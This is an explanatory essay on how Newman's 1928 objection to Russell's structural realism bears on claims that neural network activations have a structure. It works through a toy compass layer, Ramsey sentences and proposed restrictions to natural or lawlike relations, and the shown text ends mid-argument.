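# The Newman objection to structural claims about neural network representations

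## Structural claims about a network's activations

The Newman objection is an argument against the idea that someone could know the structure of a thing and nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of what physics can teach about the world. Researchers who study neural networks now often describe what a network represents in structural terms. They say, for instance, that the months of the year lie on a circle inside a language model, or that the names of cities lie on something like a map. Whether the objection applies to these descriptions depends on exactly what they mean, and researchers tend to use the same words for several different claims.

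### Activation vectors and activation space

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives, using weights set during training. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is its activation vector for that input.

An activation vector from a layer with *n* units gives a point in a space of *n* dimensions, with one axis for each unit, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. The layer's activation space is the set of all such possible points. Points and regions in this space stand in spatial relations. For example, Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that one pair of points can be closer together than another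 pair, and that one region can be part of another.

Activation spaces in working language models have thousands of dimensions, so this example uses one small enough to draw. A simple network takes one of the four compass points as its input and has a layer with two units. The layer gives (0, 1) for north, (1, 0) for east, (0, −1) for south and (−1, 0) for west. These points are the corners of a square standing on its tip. North is √2 (about 1.41) from east and west and 2 from south, so its nearest neighbours are east and west. Each of the other points is likewise nearest to the two beside it on the compass, so joining nearest neighbours makes a ring of four.

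### Structure and isomorphism

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure in the logician's sense, S = ⟨U, R⟩, as a non-empty set U of objects together with an ordered list R of relations on those objects. In the compass layer, U holds the four activation vectors and R holds one relation, "is a nearest neighbour of". On this definition, the relation is just the list of pairs that stand in it. There are eight pairs: north–east, east–south, south–west, west–north, and the same four in reverse.

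Philosophers call such a list the extension of a relation, and the relation's meaning its intension. Two relations can have the same extension but different intensions. Quine's stock example uses properties: "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals but mean different things. An abstract structure keeps the extensions of relations but not their meanings, and it likewise treats objects as what Frigg and Votsis call "featureless dummies".

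Because a structural description leaves out so much, very different things can share a structure. Three people ordered by height have the same structure as three books ordered by price or three suitcases ordered by weight. Two sets with the same structure are called isomorphic, which means that their members can be matched one-to-one so that two objects are related in one set exactly when their partners are related in the other. The compass layer is isomorphic to the four seasons under the relation "comes directly before or after". If north is paired with spring, east with summer, south with autumn and west with winter, neighbours are paired with neighbours. Some pairings don't preserve this relation. If east is paired with autumn and south with summer instead, north and east are neighbours but spring and autumn are not. Of the 24 ways to pair the four vectors with the four seasons, 8 preserve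 the relation.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher reports that the compass layer's activations "have the structure of a ring of four". The report could mean any of the following.

1. Some relation on the four activation vectors has the structure of a ring of four.
2. A named relation has that structure: the vectors form a ring when each joins to its nearest neighbours in activation space.
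3. The labelled vectors have it: the ring of nearest neighbours runs from the vector for north to those for east, south and west and back to north, as the compass does.
4. The network uses the ring in producing its outputs.

The claim that *some* relation forms a ring is purely structural, because it describes the arrangement without specifying the relation. Naming nearness as the relation adds something that a measurement could contradict. If the four vectors lay at equal intervals along a straight line, nearness would form a chain with two ends, and the claim that it forms a ring would be false. This result would not refute the claim that some relation forms a ring.

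The points can form a ring even if their labels are not in compass order. Suppose training had gone differently, so that the layer gave (1, 0) for north and (0, 1) for east, with south and west as before. The layer would still produce the same four points, and connecting nearest neighbours would still form a ring. But north would be next to south and opposite west, whereas on a compass north is opposite south.

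A network can contain a correctly labelled ring that plays no part in what the network does. For example, the later layers might check only whether the first number is greater than zero, which is enough to tell east from the other three directions. A different network, which has to give the new heading after a right turn, could use the ring's arrangement by sending each vector (x, y) to (y, −x). This is a quarter turn of the whole plane that carries north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north.

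The claim about labelled vectors implies both the claim about nearness and the claim about some relation or other. A claim about use does not imply the claim about nearness, because a network could use a ring among its states that cannot be seen from distances in activation space.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer scale, with six levels, for claims about single features. A feature is roughly whatever in the activations corresponds to one concept, such as "is written in French". At the lowest level, some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. Higher up, an analyst has recovered the feature's own direction in activation space, or has shown that changing the feature changes behaviour by the expected route. At the top, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of interventions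 that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues warn that the levels do not form a chain of implications and that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next, a caution that also applies to claims about rings.

### Structural claims in current research

Published claims are rarely purely structural. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues reported in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) that similarities among language models' activations for colour words partly match the similarities that people perceive among the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that a linear probe, a small model trained to read a property of the input from activation vectors, can recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. Both papers concern labelled states and specify the measurement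 they apply to those states. Neither result by itself shows that a model uses the structure found in its activations, and Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful probe does not imply such use.

The closest real example to the compass layer is the circle of months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why calendar months form a circle in language models while historical years form a curved line. They trace both shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they fall in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are. For simple models that learn word vectors from such counts, they prove that this symmetry determines the geometry. Along the main axes of variation, the month vectors trace cosines and sines of the time of year.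 The slowest cosine and sine form a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Four equally spaced items on that circle would sit at the corners of a square, as the compass inputs do. The predicted shapes closely match those in large language models.

In one test, Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occur together and retrained the word vectors. The months still formed a circle at moderate vector sizes. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, so that the evidence for the calendar's shape is spread across the vocabulary and not only in the month names.

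### Why structure appeals

The usual alternative to describing structure is to list features one by one, but many researchers doubt that the listed features are real. One source of doubt is the definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and does not firmly commit to any of them. Listing single units instead is also unreliable, because many units respond to several unrelated things, and what a unit responds to can depend on the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a rotation, and the compass layer can show it too. If its activation space is rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, north moves to about (0.71, 0.71) and east to about (0.71, −0.71). Before the rotation, one unit tracked east against west and the other north against south. Afterwards, both units respond to all four directions.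 The rotation completely changes the list of what each unit detects but preserves every distance, and therefore the ring.

More recent methods look for features that do not correspond to individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that two such dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Broader clusters of related features may be more consistent. The survey also notes that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of the person naming the feature, and that several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence. It calls this problem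 the ontology question. Given these findings, one might reasonably ask how the activations are arranged instead of which features exist.

Philosophers of science have made this move before. Past theories that predicted well often posited things that later science dropped, which gives some reason to doubt the things current theories posit. In 1989 John Worrall proposed keeping a theory's structure and giving up the claim to know the nature of the things it posits. His main case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes, was nineteenth-century optics. Fresnel thought of light as a disturbance in an elastic solid, the ether, and Maxwell replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field, but the two theories were continuous in mathematical form. Worrall's position, structural realism, is realism about that form. He was writing about physics, so the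 comparison with autoencoder features is only an analogy, but the motive is much the same because in both cases the entities change while an arrangement seems to persist.

It is less certain how far structure persists across neural networks. A strong version of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that separately trained models converge on a shared form of internal representation. Barez and colleagues find this less well supported than the weaker idea that models converge on similar algorithms, and they note that recent work has found that the similarity measurements behind the strong version are fragile. The instability of features is a reason to look at structure, but it is not yet evidence that structure is stable.

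### Who holds structuralist views of representation

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to establish whether machine learning researchers take up structuralist positions without saying so. The study sorts papers into four positions:

- structural realism, on which structures exist in nature and science discovers them;
- structural idealism, on which people impose structures in order to organise and predict;
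- eliminative structuralism, on which only structures exist and the entities in them are mere nodes;
- non-eliminative structuralism, on which structures are abstract mathematical objects and entities exist but get their identity from their place in one.

Whether the Newman objection applies to a paper's structural claim depends on whether the paper treats units and features as things in their own right or only as nodes, and on whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed. If the structure is discovered, it also matters whether it is an empirical pattern in particular data or a piece of abstract mathematics.

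A search of four databases yielded 27 papers, which Culcu narrowed to ten and then to five for close reading. Culcu classified three of the five as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism, and none as structural realism. Culcu concludes that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools for building useful representations.

Five papers are too few to support such a broad conclusion. One person did all the coding, and Culcu acknowledges that the choice of papers depended partly on how accessible they were to that person. The selection also leans towards general discussions of interpretability and explanation, and includes none of the studies of colours, maps or months. Those studies would probably have changed the result. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to the statistics of language, and Gurnee and Tegmark take their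 findings as evidence of representations that reflect the real world. Both look like discovered, empirical structure by the study's own criteria, and the study found no examples in that category. The classification does offer a vocabulary for a usually unstated assumption about whether the structure belongs to the network and its data or to the person describing them.

That assumption also matters for the compass layer. A researcher who reports a ring of four has chosen to look at nearest neighbours, has kept track of which input produced which vector, and may have an opinion about what the later layers do with the result. Without all of that, the claim is only that some relation on four states has the structure of a ring. Writers on neural networks seldom ask how much this bare structural claim tells us about a network, although Williams notes in a footnote that worries about the triviality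 of isomorphism go back at least to Newman. If the claim tells us very little, what has to be added to it, and on what grounds?

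## Newman's theorem and what it proves

The bare claim that some relation on a set has a given structure implies nothing about the set except how many members it has. Newman proved this to criticise Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), a book about what modern physics lets people know about the world.

### Russell's thesis

Russell started from percepts, the things a person is directly aware of, such as a musical note or a patch of red. He held that percepts have causes outside the mind, and that we know about these causes only by inference because nobody perceives them.

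Russell argued that we can infer differences between stimuli from differences between perceptions. If someone hears two notes at once, two different stimuli must have reached the ear. If the notes form a series from low to high, the stimuli also form a series, in some respect that corresponds causally to pitch. We cannot infer what that respect is in itself. Russell extended the point to everything outside experience, where "it is only structure that we can validly infer". Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge of structure to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

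Newman found the thesis attractive because it allows some knowledge of things nobody can perceive and gives a clear sense to questions such as whether matter consists of atoms. He illustrated the second point with the London Underground, which is best described by a plan of each station and a map on which every station is a single dot. In that sense the Underground "consists of atoms", and the property is purely structural. Newman thought that whether matter has the same property is a real question that evidence has to settle. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, take this as a test for any account of scientific knowledge, which must treat the structure of the world as something people discover, not stipulate. Following Newman, they object that Russell's account fails the test.

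Newman knew the book well. According to *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness, 2012), he attended the 1926 lectures on which Russell based parts of the book and helped prepare two chapters for publication. He gave his criticism as a talk in Cambridge in December 1927, four months before it appeared in the journal *Mind*.

### The theorem and its proof

Newman used "the same structure" to mean isomorphism. One of his examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. He called its structure cyclical. The compass layer's activation vectors form the same ring of four when the relation is nearness.

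The theorem says that any four things whatever form such a ring under some relation. In general form:

> Let ⟨U, R⟩ be a structure, and let V be any set with as many members as U. Then there is a relation R′ on V such that ⟨V, R′⟩ is isomorphic to ⟨U, R⟩.

Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a short proof, which he credits to the philosopher Jeffrey Ketland. For a single relation between pairs, it goes like this:

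1. Since U and V have the same number of members, there is a one-to-one matching *f* that pairs each member of U with a member of V. Any such matching will do.
2. Carry the relation across the matching. That is, let R′ hold between *f*(a) and *f*(b) exactly when R holds between a and b.
3. By this definition, a and b are related in U exactly when their partners are related in V. So *f* is an isomorphism.

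The same construction works for relations among three or more things, using triples or longer lists instead of pairs. If the structure has several relations, the same matching transfers each of them to V. If V has more members than U, the construction puts the structure on part of V and leaves out the rest.

The proof uses no information about what the members of V are. It assumes that any list of pairs counts as a relation, which Newman pointed out was Russell's own definition. For example, four things form 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists, and these include every structure that one two-place relation can give to four things.

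Suppose four of an untrained network's random starting weights are 0.31, −0.08, 0.77 and −0.52. We can match them with north, east, south and west, in that order, and define a relation that holds between two weights when their directions are next to each other on the compass ring. The relation then holds between 0.31 and −0.08, −0.08 and 0.77, 0.77 and −0.52, and −0.52 and 0.31, in both orders. These eight ordered pairs make the weights a ring of four, although the network has never received a compass direction as input.

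There are 24 ways to match the four directions with the four weights, and each ring results from 8 of them, so there are 24 ÷ 8 = 3 different rings on the weights. Each ring is determined by which weight sits opposite 0.31, which can be 0.77, −0.08 or −0.52. All three rings exist at once, and so do relations that arrange the same weights in a chain or as a hub with three spokes. "These weights have the structure of a ring" and "these weights have the structure of a chain" are therefore both true, if each means only that some relation has that structure.

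For *n* of three or more, *n* items can be arranged in (*n* − 1)!/2 different rings. The activation vectors of the twelve months can therefore be arranged in 19,958,400 rings, only one of which follows calendar order.

The theorem also covers infinite sets. If activations can take any real value, a layer with two units has as many possible activation vectors as three-dimensional space has points. So some relations on the layer's two-dimensional activation space have the full structure of three-dimensional geometry.

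### Trivial or false

Newman took Russell to be claiming that there is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R, and that we know nothing about R except that it exists. By the theorem, any collection with the right number of members has structure W with respect to some relation. The only thing left to discover in physics would then be how many things there are.

Russell could reply by saying which relation he meant. Newman guessed that it was causal continuity, so that two events are close together in the structure when one is causally continuous with the other. If Russell knows only that causal continuity generates structure W, then "causally continuous" is just a name for whatever relation generates W, and the claim is as empty as before. If he knows something more, such as what it is for one event to happen next to another, then he knows something about the external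 world besides its structure, and his thesis is false.

A claim about a network can go wrong in the same way. If a researcher reports that the months form a circle under "representational proximity", but explains this proximity only as the relation under which the months form a circle, the phrase adds nothing to the claim. If the researcher instead means straight-line distance between activation vectors, the claim has content, but it depends on knowing more about distance than the pattern it makes.

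Newman's problem remains even after the objects are specified because, as Demopoulos and Friedman stress, it concerns the choice among relations on those objects. Someone who knows that the objects are these four weights, and knows all their values, can still arrange them in a ring in three ways. One could try to count only natural relations, those that mark a real similarity or connection, but Newman thought Russell had no acceptable way to pick them out.

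Russell wanted his theory to go beyond phenomenalism, the view that only percepts exist. Demopoulos and Friedman also argue that if every structural claim about unperceived events follows from the number of those events, then his theory adds only that number to what phenomenalists already accept.

### Russell's letter

Russell replied to Newman on 24 April 1928, in a letter that Landini (2017) quotes at length in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*. Russell conceded that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", as Newman had made obvious, and wrote that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point" himself.

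Russell went on to say that he had not really meant what he wrote. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time. He had also assumed that both can stand in the relation of co-punctuality, which holds among five events when they share a region, and that people can perceive this relation. This amounts to choosing the second side of Newman's dilemma, since he names a relation and claims to know it from experience. He added that he had not had time to work out how far co-punctuality would protect him from the criticism or weaken the rest of his theory.

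Scholars disagree about one remark in the letter. After agreeing that a bare structural claim is only a claim about number, Russell added in parentheses that such a claim is less trivial than it seems if the number is finite. Landini argues that a "not" is missing before "finite". He bases this on well-orderings, which arrange a set in a line so that every non-empty selection of members has a first one. The number of members determines the structure of a well-ordering only if the set is finite. For example, the whole numbers in their usual order have no last member, but they do have one if 1 moves to the end. Landini infers that Russell believed his theory was safe as long as there were infinitely many events. Russell did assume, in *The Analysis of Matter*, that events can be well ordered.

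The evidence for a missing word is weak. Landini concedes that the typed original shows no sign of one, and that Russell seems to have read it carefully before signing. The sentence also makes sense as it stands, because we would learn a good deal by learning that the world contains some definite finite number of events. Landini remarks in a footnote that it is hard to imagine how anyone would test such a claim.

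Even if Landini is right about what Russell meant, Newman's theorem still applies to infinite sets. The size of an infinite set does not determine the structure of a *particular* ordering of it, but Newman's argument requires only that *some* relation on the set has the structure in question. The same infinite set has both an ordering with a last member and one without.

Scholars disagree about how much the objection changed Russell's mind. Grattan-Guinness thinks Russell never fully dealt with the difficulties, and notes that he left two long follow-up letters from Newman unanswered. Landini holds that Russell kept his structural realism and thought one extra assumption was enough to save it: that each percept corresponds to events that cause it. Pashby, in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Newman had only exposed an ambiguity, which Russell could already resolve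 because he held that people perceive some relations. On both Landini's and Pashby's accounts, the defence relies on more than the mere existence of a structure.

### The Ramsey sentence

Later philosophers restated Newman's objection for scientific theories in general. A theory usually combines observational terms, such as "the pointer moves", with theoretical terms for things nobody can observe, such as "has positive charge". The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929 to replace each theoretical term with a variable, and to put "there are properties and relations such that" in front of the result. If Θ(O, T) is a theory with observational terms O and theoretical terms T, its Ramsey sentence is

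∃X Θ(O, X),

which means that there are relations X that fit into the theory where the theoretical terms stood.

Frigg and Votsis illustrate the method with the law that bodies with opposite charges attract each other:

∀x∀y [(Px ∧ Ny) → A(x, y)].

Here P stands for positive charge, N for negative charge and A for attraction. Replacing all three gives

∃X∃Y∃Z ∀x∀y [(Xx ∧ Yy) → Z(x, y)].

The law's Ramsey sentence amounts to the claim that there are two properties and a relation such that anything with the first property stands in that relation to anything with the second. This is true in any world, because the relation can be the one that holds between everything and everything. The original law was a discovery about electricity, but none of that content remains in its Ramsey sentence.

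A full theory loses less, because its observational terms stay in place. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, worked out exactly what remains. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with relations on them, that makes the theory true. It is empirically correct if its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the real world. Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with as many unobservable objects as the real world contains. (The theorem counts every list of pairs as a relation, as Newman's does.)

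If the Ramsey sentence is true, the real world contains relations that satisfy the theory, so the world with those relations is itself the required model. For the converse, Ketland applies Newman's construction to a model that is empirically correct and has as many unobservable objects as the real world. The first condition allows the model's observable objects to be matched with the real ones, and the second allows the same for its unobservable objects. Carrying the model's theoretical relations across these matchings gives relations in the real world that satisfy the theory.

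Beyond getting the observations right, a Ramsey sentence therefore adds only a claim about how many objects there are. This is a problem for structural realists who, like Worrall, use the Ramsey sentence to state what a theory gets right about the unobservable world. They wanted more than the view that a good theory fits the observable facts, but Ketland judges that they end up very close to it.

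Ketland also corrected a detail in Demopoulos and Friedman's argument. They had written that a theory's Ramsey sentence must be true if the theory is consistent, has the right number of objects and has only true observational consequences. But a theory can have only true observational consequences and still have no empirically correct model. Ketland's example comes from arithmetic, where statements about numbers stand in for observations. The theory proves of each number that it lacks a certain property, and also proves that some number has it. All its purely arithmetical theorems are true, but no model of it can contain only the ordinary numbers.

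A Ramsey sentence reduces to a claim about how many things there are only when it contains no observational terms. A more common mistake is to suppose that every Ramsey sentence reduces to such a claim. In a 2013 post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland attributes this mistake to Worrall, whose summary of the objection makes it easier to dismiss.

Suppose a theory states that a small navigating network has four internal states arranged in a ring, that each compass input puts it into one of them, that a right turn moves it one step round the ring, and that each state produces the correct heading. If inputs and outputs count as observable and everything inside counts as theoretical, then by Ketland's result the theory's Ramsey sentence requires only that the network give correct headings and have enough internal parts. A network that looked up every heading in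 a stored list could also satisfy it.

The comparison is limited because nobody can perceive an electron, whereas a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation in it. Ketland says the framework that divides vocabulary into observable and theoretical has many problems, and that he uses it because his opponents do. Russell thought he could describe the unperceived world only through "some relation", but a researcher who describes a network that way could usually have named the relation and measured it.

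### Can a trivial claim still be informative?

Votsis accepts the theorem but denies that it makes structural knowledge worthless. He argues that a fact that follows from mathematics can still be informative when someone discovers it by observation. His example is a collection of 133 objects and another of 123. Arithmetic gives the total, 256, without counting, but a person who counts the objects one by one and reaches 256 has still learned something about them. Similarly, set theory gives every structure that a set of a given size could have, but does not determine which one matters. Scientists single one out by finding that relations among observable things have that structure, and then infer that the unobservable causes share it.

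The counting example shows that a conclusion can be reached empirically, but that doesn't make the conclusion any stronger. A researcher may measure the compass layer and find that nearness forms a ring, but the claim that *some* relation forms one is still empty. Votsis comes close to granting this when he calls the bare existence claim "obviously uninformative". His defence applies to a stronger claim, that the structure found among observable things also holds among their causes, with each cause linked to its effect. That claim relies on the causal link as well as the structure.

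Votsis's second argument draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine. Critics of structural realism say that structure cannot single out the intended relation, and Votsis replies that nothing else can either. He argues that any attempt to fix what a word refers to relies on other words, whose reference raises the same question, so the most anyone can hope to know is a structure that observation has picked out. If this is right, it applies to every word in every science, and "distance between activation vectors" has the same problem as "temperature". The argument gives no reason to prefer "some relation forms a ring" to "nearness forms a ring", since only the claim about nearness comes with a procedure that could show it to be false.

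Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the dispute confuses two readings of Russell. On the first, we replace every non-logical term of a theory with "there is something such that", which leaves only a claim about how many objects there are, as Newman said. On the second, we know a structure up to isomorphism, which means we know how the relations are arranged among the objects but not which object is which. Lutz argues that such knowledge is far from trivial, and that on this reading Newman's objection merely expresses what structural realists believe.

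Knowing that nearness arranges the compass layer's four unlabelled states in a ring is knowledge of this kind. But it assumes a particular relation, nearness. Someone who claims to know "the structure" of a layer up to isomorphism still has to say why one of the 65,536 relations on four states is the relevant one. Once that choice is made, the theorem does not undermine Lutz's second reading, but it provides no basis for the choice.

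Demopoulos and Friedman mention another possible reply to Newman's objection. For infinite sets, the guarantee that a suitable relation exists depends on strong assumptions of set theory, so someone with a stricter idea of logic, such as Wittgenstein's in the *Tractatus*, might treat "there is a relation with this structure" as an empirical claim. That could matter for physics, but it doesn't for a finite set of activation vectors, because anyone can list the required pairs in full.

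### Which claims about networks become trivial

A claim about a network is trivial if it requires only that some relation on the network's states have a certain structure, because this constrains only the number of states. For example, "some relation on the compass layer's activation vectors forms a ring of four" requires only that the four inputs produce four different vectors. This requirement fails if the layer gives the same vector for north and south, which leaves only three vectors. But a researcher can check whether the vectors differ without mentioning rings.

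Claims about representation often have this form implicitly. When someone says that a network represents a domain because its states are isomorphic to it, they usually make the relation in the domain clear but may not specify the relation among the states. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, observes that the content of any "structural representation claim" seems to be a Ramsey sentence. He was writing about scientific theories, but the point also applies to networks. The four random weights are isomorphic to the compass in this sense. For the same reason, any two networks with the same number of states "share a structure" if the relations on both sides can be anything.

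Adding input labels does not remove the problem if the relation is still unspecified. We can match each compass direction with the vector it produces, then define a relation that links the vectors for north, east, south and west in a ring, in that order. We can do this whatever the vectors are, so the labels become informative only when the relation is also specified.

The theorem doesn't undermine claims about a named and measurable relation, such as Karkada and colleagues' circle of months or Gurnee and Tegmark's maps. But naming a relation doesn't identify a single structure that belongs to the layer itself. In the compass layer, "is a nearest neighbour of" forms a ring, while "is farthest from" splits the same four vectors into two pairs, north with south and east with west. Both are facts about the vectors, so "the structure of the layer" is incomplete until someone says which relation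 it concerns.

Claims that a network uses a structure also survive Newman's objection, provided that "use" means more than the existence of a matching. The theorem guarantees that the random weights carry a ring, but not that any later layer responds to it. If a researcher counts the network as using the ring merely because someone can match its states to the steps of a ring-following procedure, the claim becomes trivial again, in the way Hilary Putnam later described for claims about computation.

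## Restricting which relations count

Newman's proof works only because any list of pairs counts as a relation. One reply is that most lists do not count. "Some relation forms a ring of four" then means "some relation *of the right kind* forms a ring of four", which can be false. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for the right kind, and critics usually object that adopting any of them means abandoning structuralism.

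*Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier, 2019) discusses a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers that helps to judge this complaint. Pure structuralism describes the world in logical vocabulary alone, with words such as "there is", "and" and "not". Weak structuralism adds a few words for particular relations, such as similarity between experiences. Chalmers thinks Newman's problem undermines the pure version but not the weak one. A repair keeps pure structuralism only if it needs nothing beyond logic. A repair that needs more weakens the position, or gives it up altogether if the repair requires knowledge of particular relations.

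### Relations that people can experience

In 1928, Rudolf Carnap tried to define the concepts of science by structure alone and met a version of Newman's problem. He responded by admitting only "founded" relations, which people can experience and which are not artificially constructed. He suggested that foundedness was general enough to count as a basic concept of logic, which would let him restrict relations and remain a pure structuralist.

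Bueno and Meier reply that generality does not make a concept logical. "Object" is just as general but arguably not logical. Logical concepts also apply in every possible situation, so they cannot rule out any situations, as a restriction on relations must.

Bueno and Meier keep founded relations but treat them as empirical, so how many there are depends on one's view of science. A constructive empiricist, who limits scientific knowledge to what the naked eye can see, admits only directly observable relations. Other empiricists also admit relations detected by instruments that work much as observation does, and realists admit any relation that instruments can detect. On each view, it takes research to find out whether a founded relation has a given structure. Bueno and Meier accept that this gives up pure structuralism, which they think makes little sense anyway because it cannot specify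 what its structures are about.

Bueno and Meier's example is a theory of collisions. Formally, it consists of a finite set, a set with two members, and two functions that assign numbers. It becomes a physical theory when the first set contains particles, the second contains a moment before the collision and a moment after it, and the functions give velocity and mass. The choice of functions restricts the theory more than the choice of objects, which Bueno and Meier stress. Someone who knows that the objects are particles can still assign numbers to them in any way, unless the numbers have to be velocities and masses.

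Requiring relations to be detectable excludes almost none of them in a neural network. A researcher can program a computer to signal whenever two activation vectors appear as a pair on an arbitrary list, and the computer then detects that relation as reliably as it measures distance. Carnap would object that the list is artificial, but that objection relies on his requirement that relations be natural, not on his requirement that they be experienced.

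### Natural relations

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties and relations are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example of "electrically charged", which is more natural than "electrically charged and not part of a fish". If only natural relations count, the arbitrary rings on a network's random weights are excluded. Newman had considered a similar distinction between real relations and "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between.

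The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that structural realists could not know which relations are natural. A structure can be abstracted from natural relations, but someone who knows only the structure cannot tell whether the relations behind it are natural.

*Ramsey equivalence* (2016) replies to Psillos that a set has structure only if some lists of its members are special. For example, a group in mathematics is a set with a rule for combining any two members, and its structure comes from singling out the triples (a, b, a·b). Knowing a group's structure already includes knowing that these triples are special, so such knowledge is compatible with structuralism. The reply is right about what structure is, but it leaves Psillos's question open, because a scientist has to discover which relations are special in the world and can't stipulate them as a mathematician does.

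Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, consider restricting properties to those that are natural, intrinsic, qualitative, contingent or causal. One of their objections to the naturalness restriction draws on the history of science. Being green and being hot once seemed to be natural properties, but each turned out to cover several different physical conditions. The same might turn out to be true of being an electron. Structural realists wanted a position that would survive such changes.

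Requiring properties to be natural can also be too strict. *Ramsey equivalence* compares the theory "something is F" with the theory "something is not G", where G means "not F", so the two theories differ only in wording. Their Ramsey sentences, which replace the names F and G with "there is a property", are "there is a property that something has" and "there is a property that something lacks". These are not equivalent if only natural properties count. In a world where the only natural property is one that everything has, the first is true and the second is false.

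One could respond by also admitting properties and relations built up from natural ones. Melia and Saatsi discuss one such restriction, to qualitative properties, which concern what things are like rather than which things they are. They point out that it fails if each thing has a quality that nothing else has, because any collection of things then shares a qualitative property, formed by joining their unique qualities with "or".

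Activation vectors and weights nearly always meet this condition, because they nearly always differ from one another. The arbitrary ring on the four random weights links two of them if "one is 0.31 and the other is −0.08, or one is −0.08 and the other is 0.77", and so on round the ring. This description mentions only numerical values, so restricting relations to qualitative ones would exclude none of the three rings.

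Lewis's proposal doesn't name any particular relation, but it still weakens pure structuralism because logic doesn't determine which relations are natural. It blocks Newman's construction only if the natural relations are few, and it helps only someone who has a way of finding them.

### Physical necessity

Melia and Saatsi prefer a different repair. Theories claim more than that certain properties go together. They often claim that the properties go together by law, or that one would change if another did. To express this, Melia and Saatsi add operators such as "it is physically necessary that", written L. For example,

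∃X L ∀x(Xx ↔ Gx)

means that there is a property X that, as a matter of physical law, belongs to all and only the things that are G. A list of the things that happen to be G does not seem to be enough, because the list would be wrong if other things had been G.

But one can use a different list for each possible world. If, in every physically possible world, the observable facts fit the theory and there are enough objects, Newman's construction supplies suitable lists for the relations in each world. *Ramsey equivalence* proves that combining these lists makes the modal version of the Ramsey sentence true.

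Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that the modal sentence adds only that the theory gets the observations right in all physically possible worlds, and that those worlds contain enough objects. He calls this position modal empiricism and thinks it may be the best one available. But he denies that it is structural realism, because it extends a theory's success to possible observations without explaining that success.

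Avoiding this result means excluding properties assembled from a different list in each world, which seems to require something like naturalness again. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that Melia and Saatsi's repair effectively needs the restriction on properties they rejected.

Smithson (2017) adds two objections in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*. First, scientists have often been wrong about what is physically necessary. For example, they once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Second, someone who knows only a theory's structure and its observable consequences can't tell which of its statements are laws. To work that out, they would need to know what the theory's terms mean, and structural realists want to do without that knowledge.

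Newman's objection can also apply to generalizations about many networks. The claim "In every network trained on this task, some relation arranges the four compass vectors in a ring" is true whenever the four vectors in each network differ, because the relation can be a different list of vector pairs for each network. Adding that the claim is physically necessary doesn't by itself overcome the objection, and it weakens pure structuralism because "physically necessary" is not a logical term.

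### The argument from success

Smithson thinks structural realists already hold a belief that answers Newman's objection. Many of them accept the no miracles argument, according to which a theory's success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theory were not at least partly right. Fresnel's theory of light, for instance, correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. Structural realists infer that unobservable relations with the structure Fresnel described cause the spot.

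They therefore believe that some relations have this structure and that the theory's success is evidence for those relations. Arbitrary lists make the first belief true, but they have nothing to do with bright spots. Smithson adds the second belief to the Ramsey sentence as a predicate, N, which applies to a fact when the no miracles argument gives direct evidence for it. N has to keep this meaning, because replacing it with a variable would leave only the claim that some relations have the structure and some further property, which is trivial again.

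The word "direct" answers an objection. The objection is that it would also be a miracle if a successful theory were wrong about how many unobservable things there are, so success supports a claim about their number, and by Newman's theorem that number guarantees the structure. Smithson replies that this reverses the order of the evidence. Astronomers can infer that there are eight planets from evidence of how the planets are arranged.

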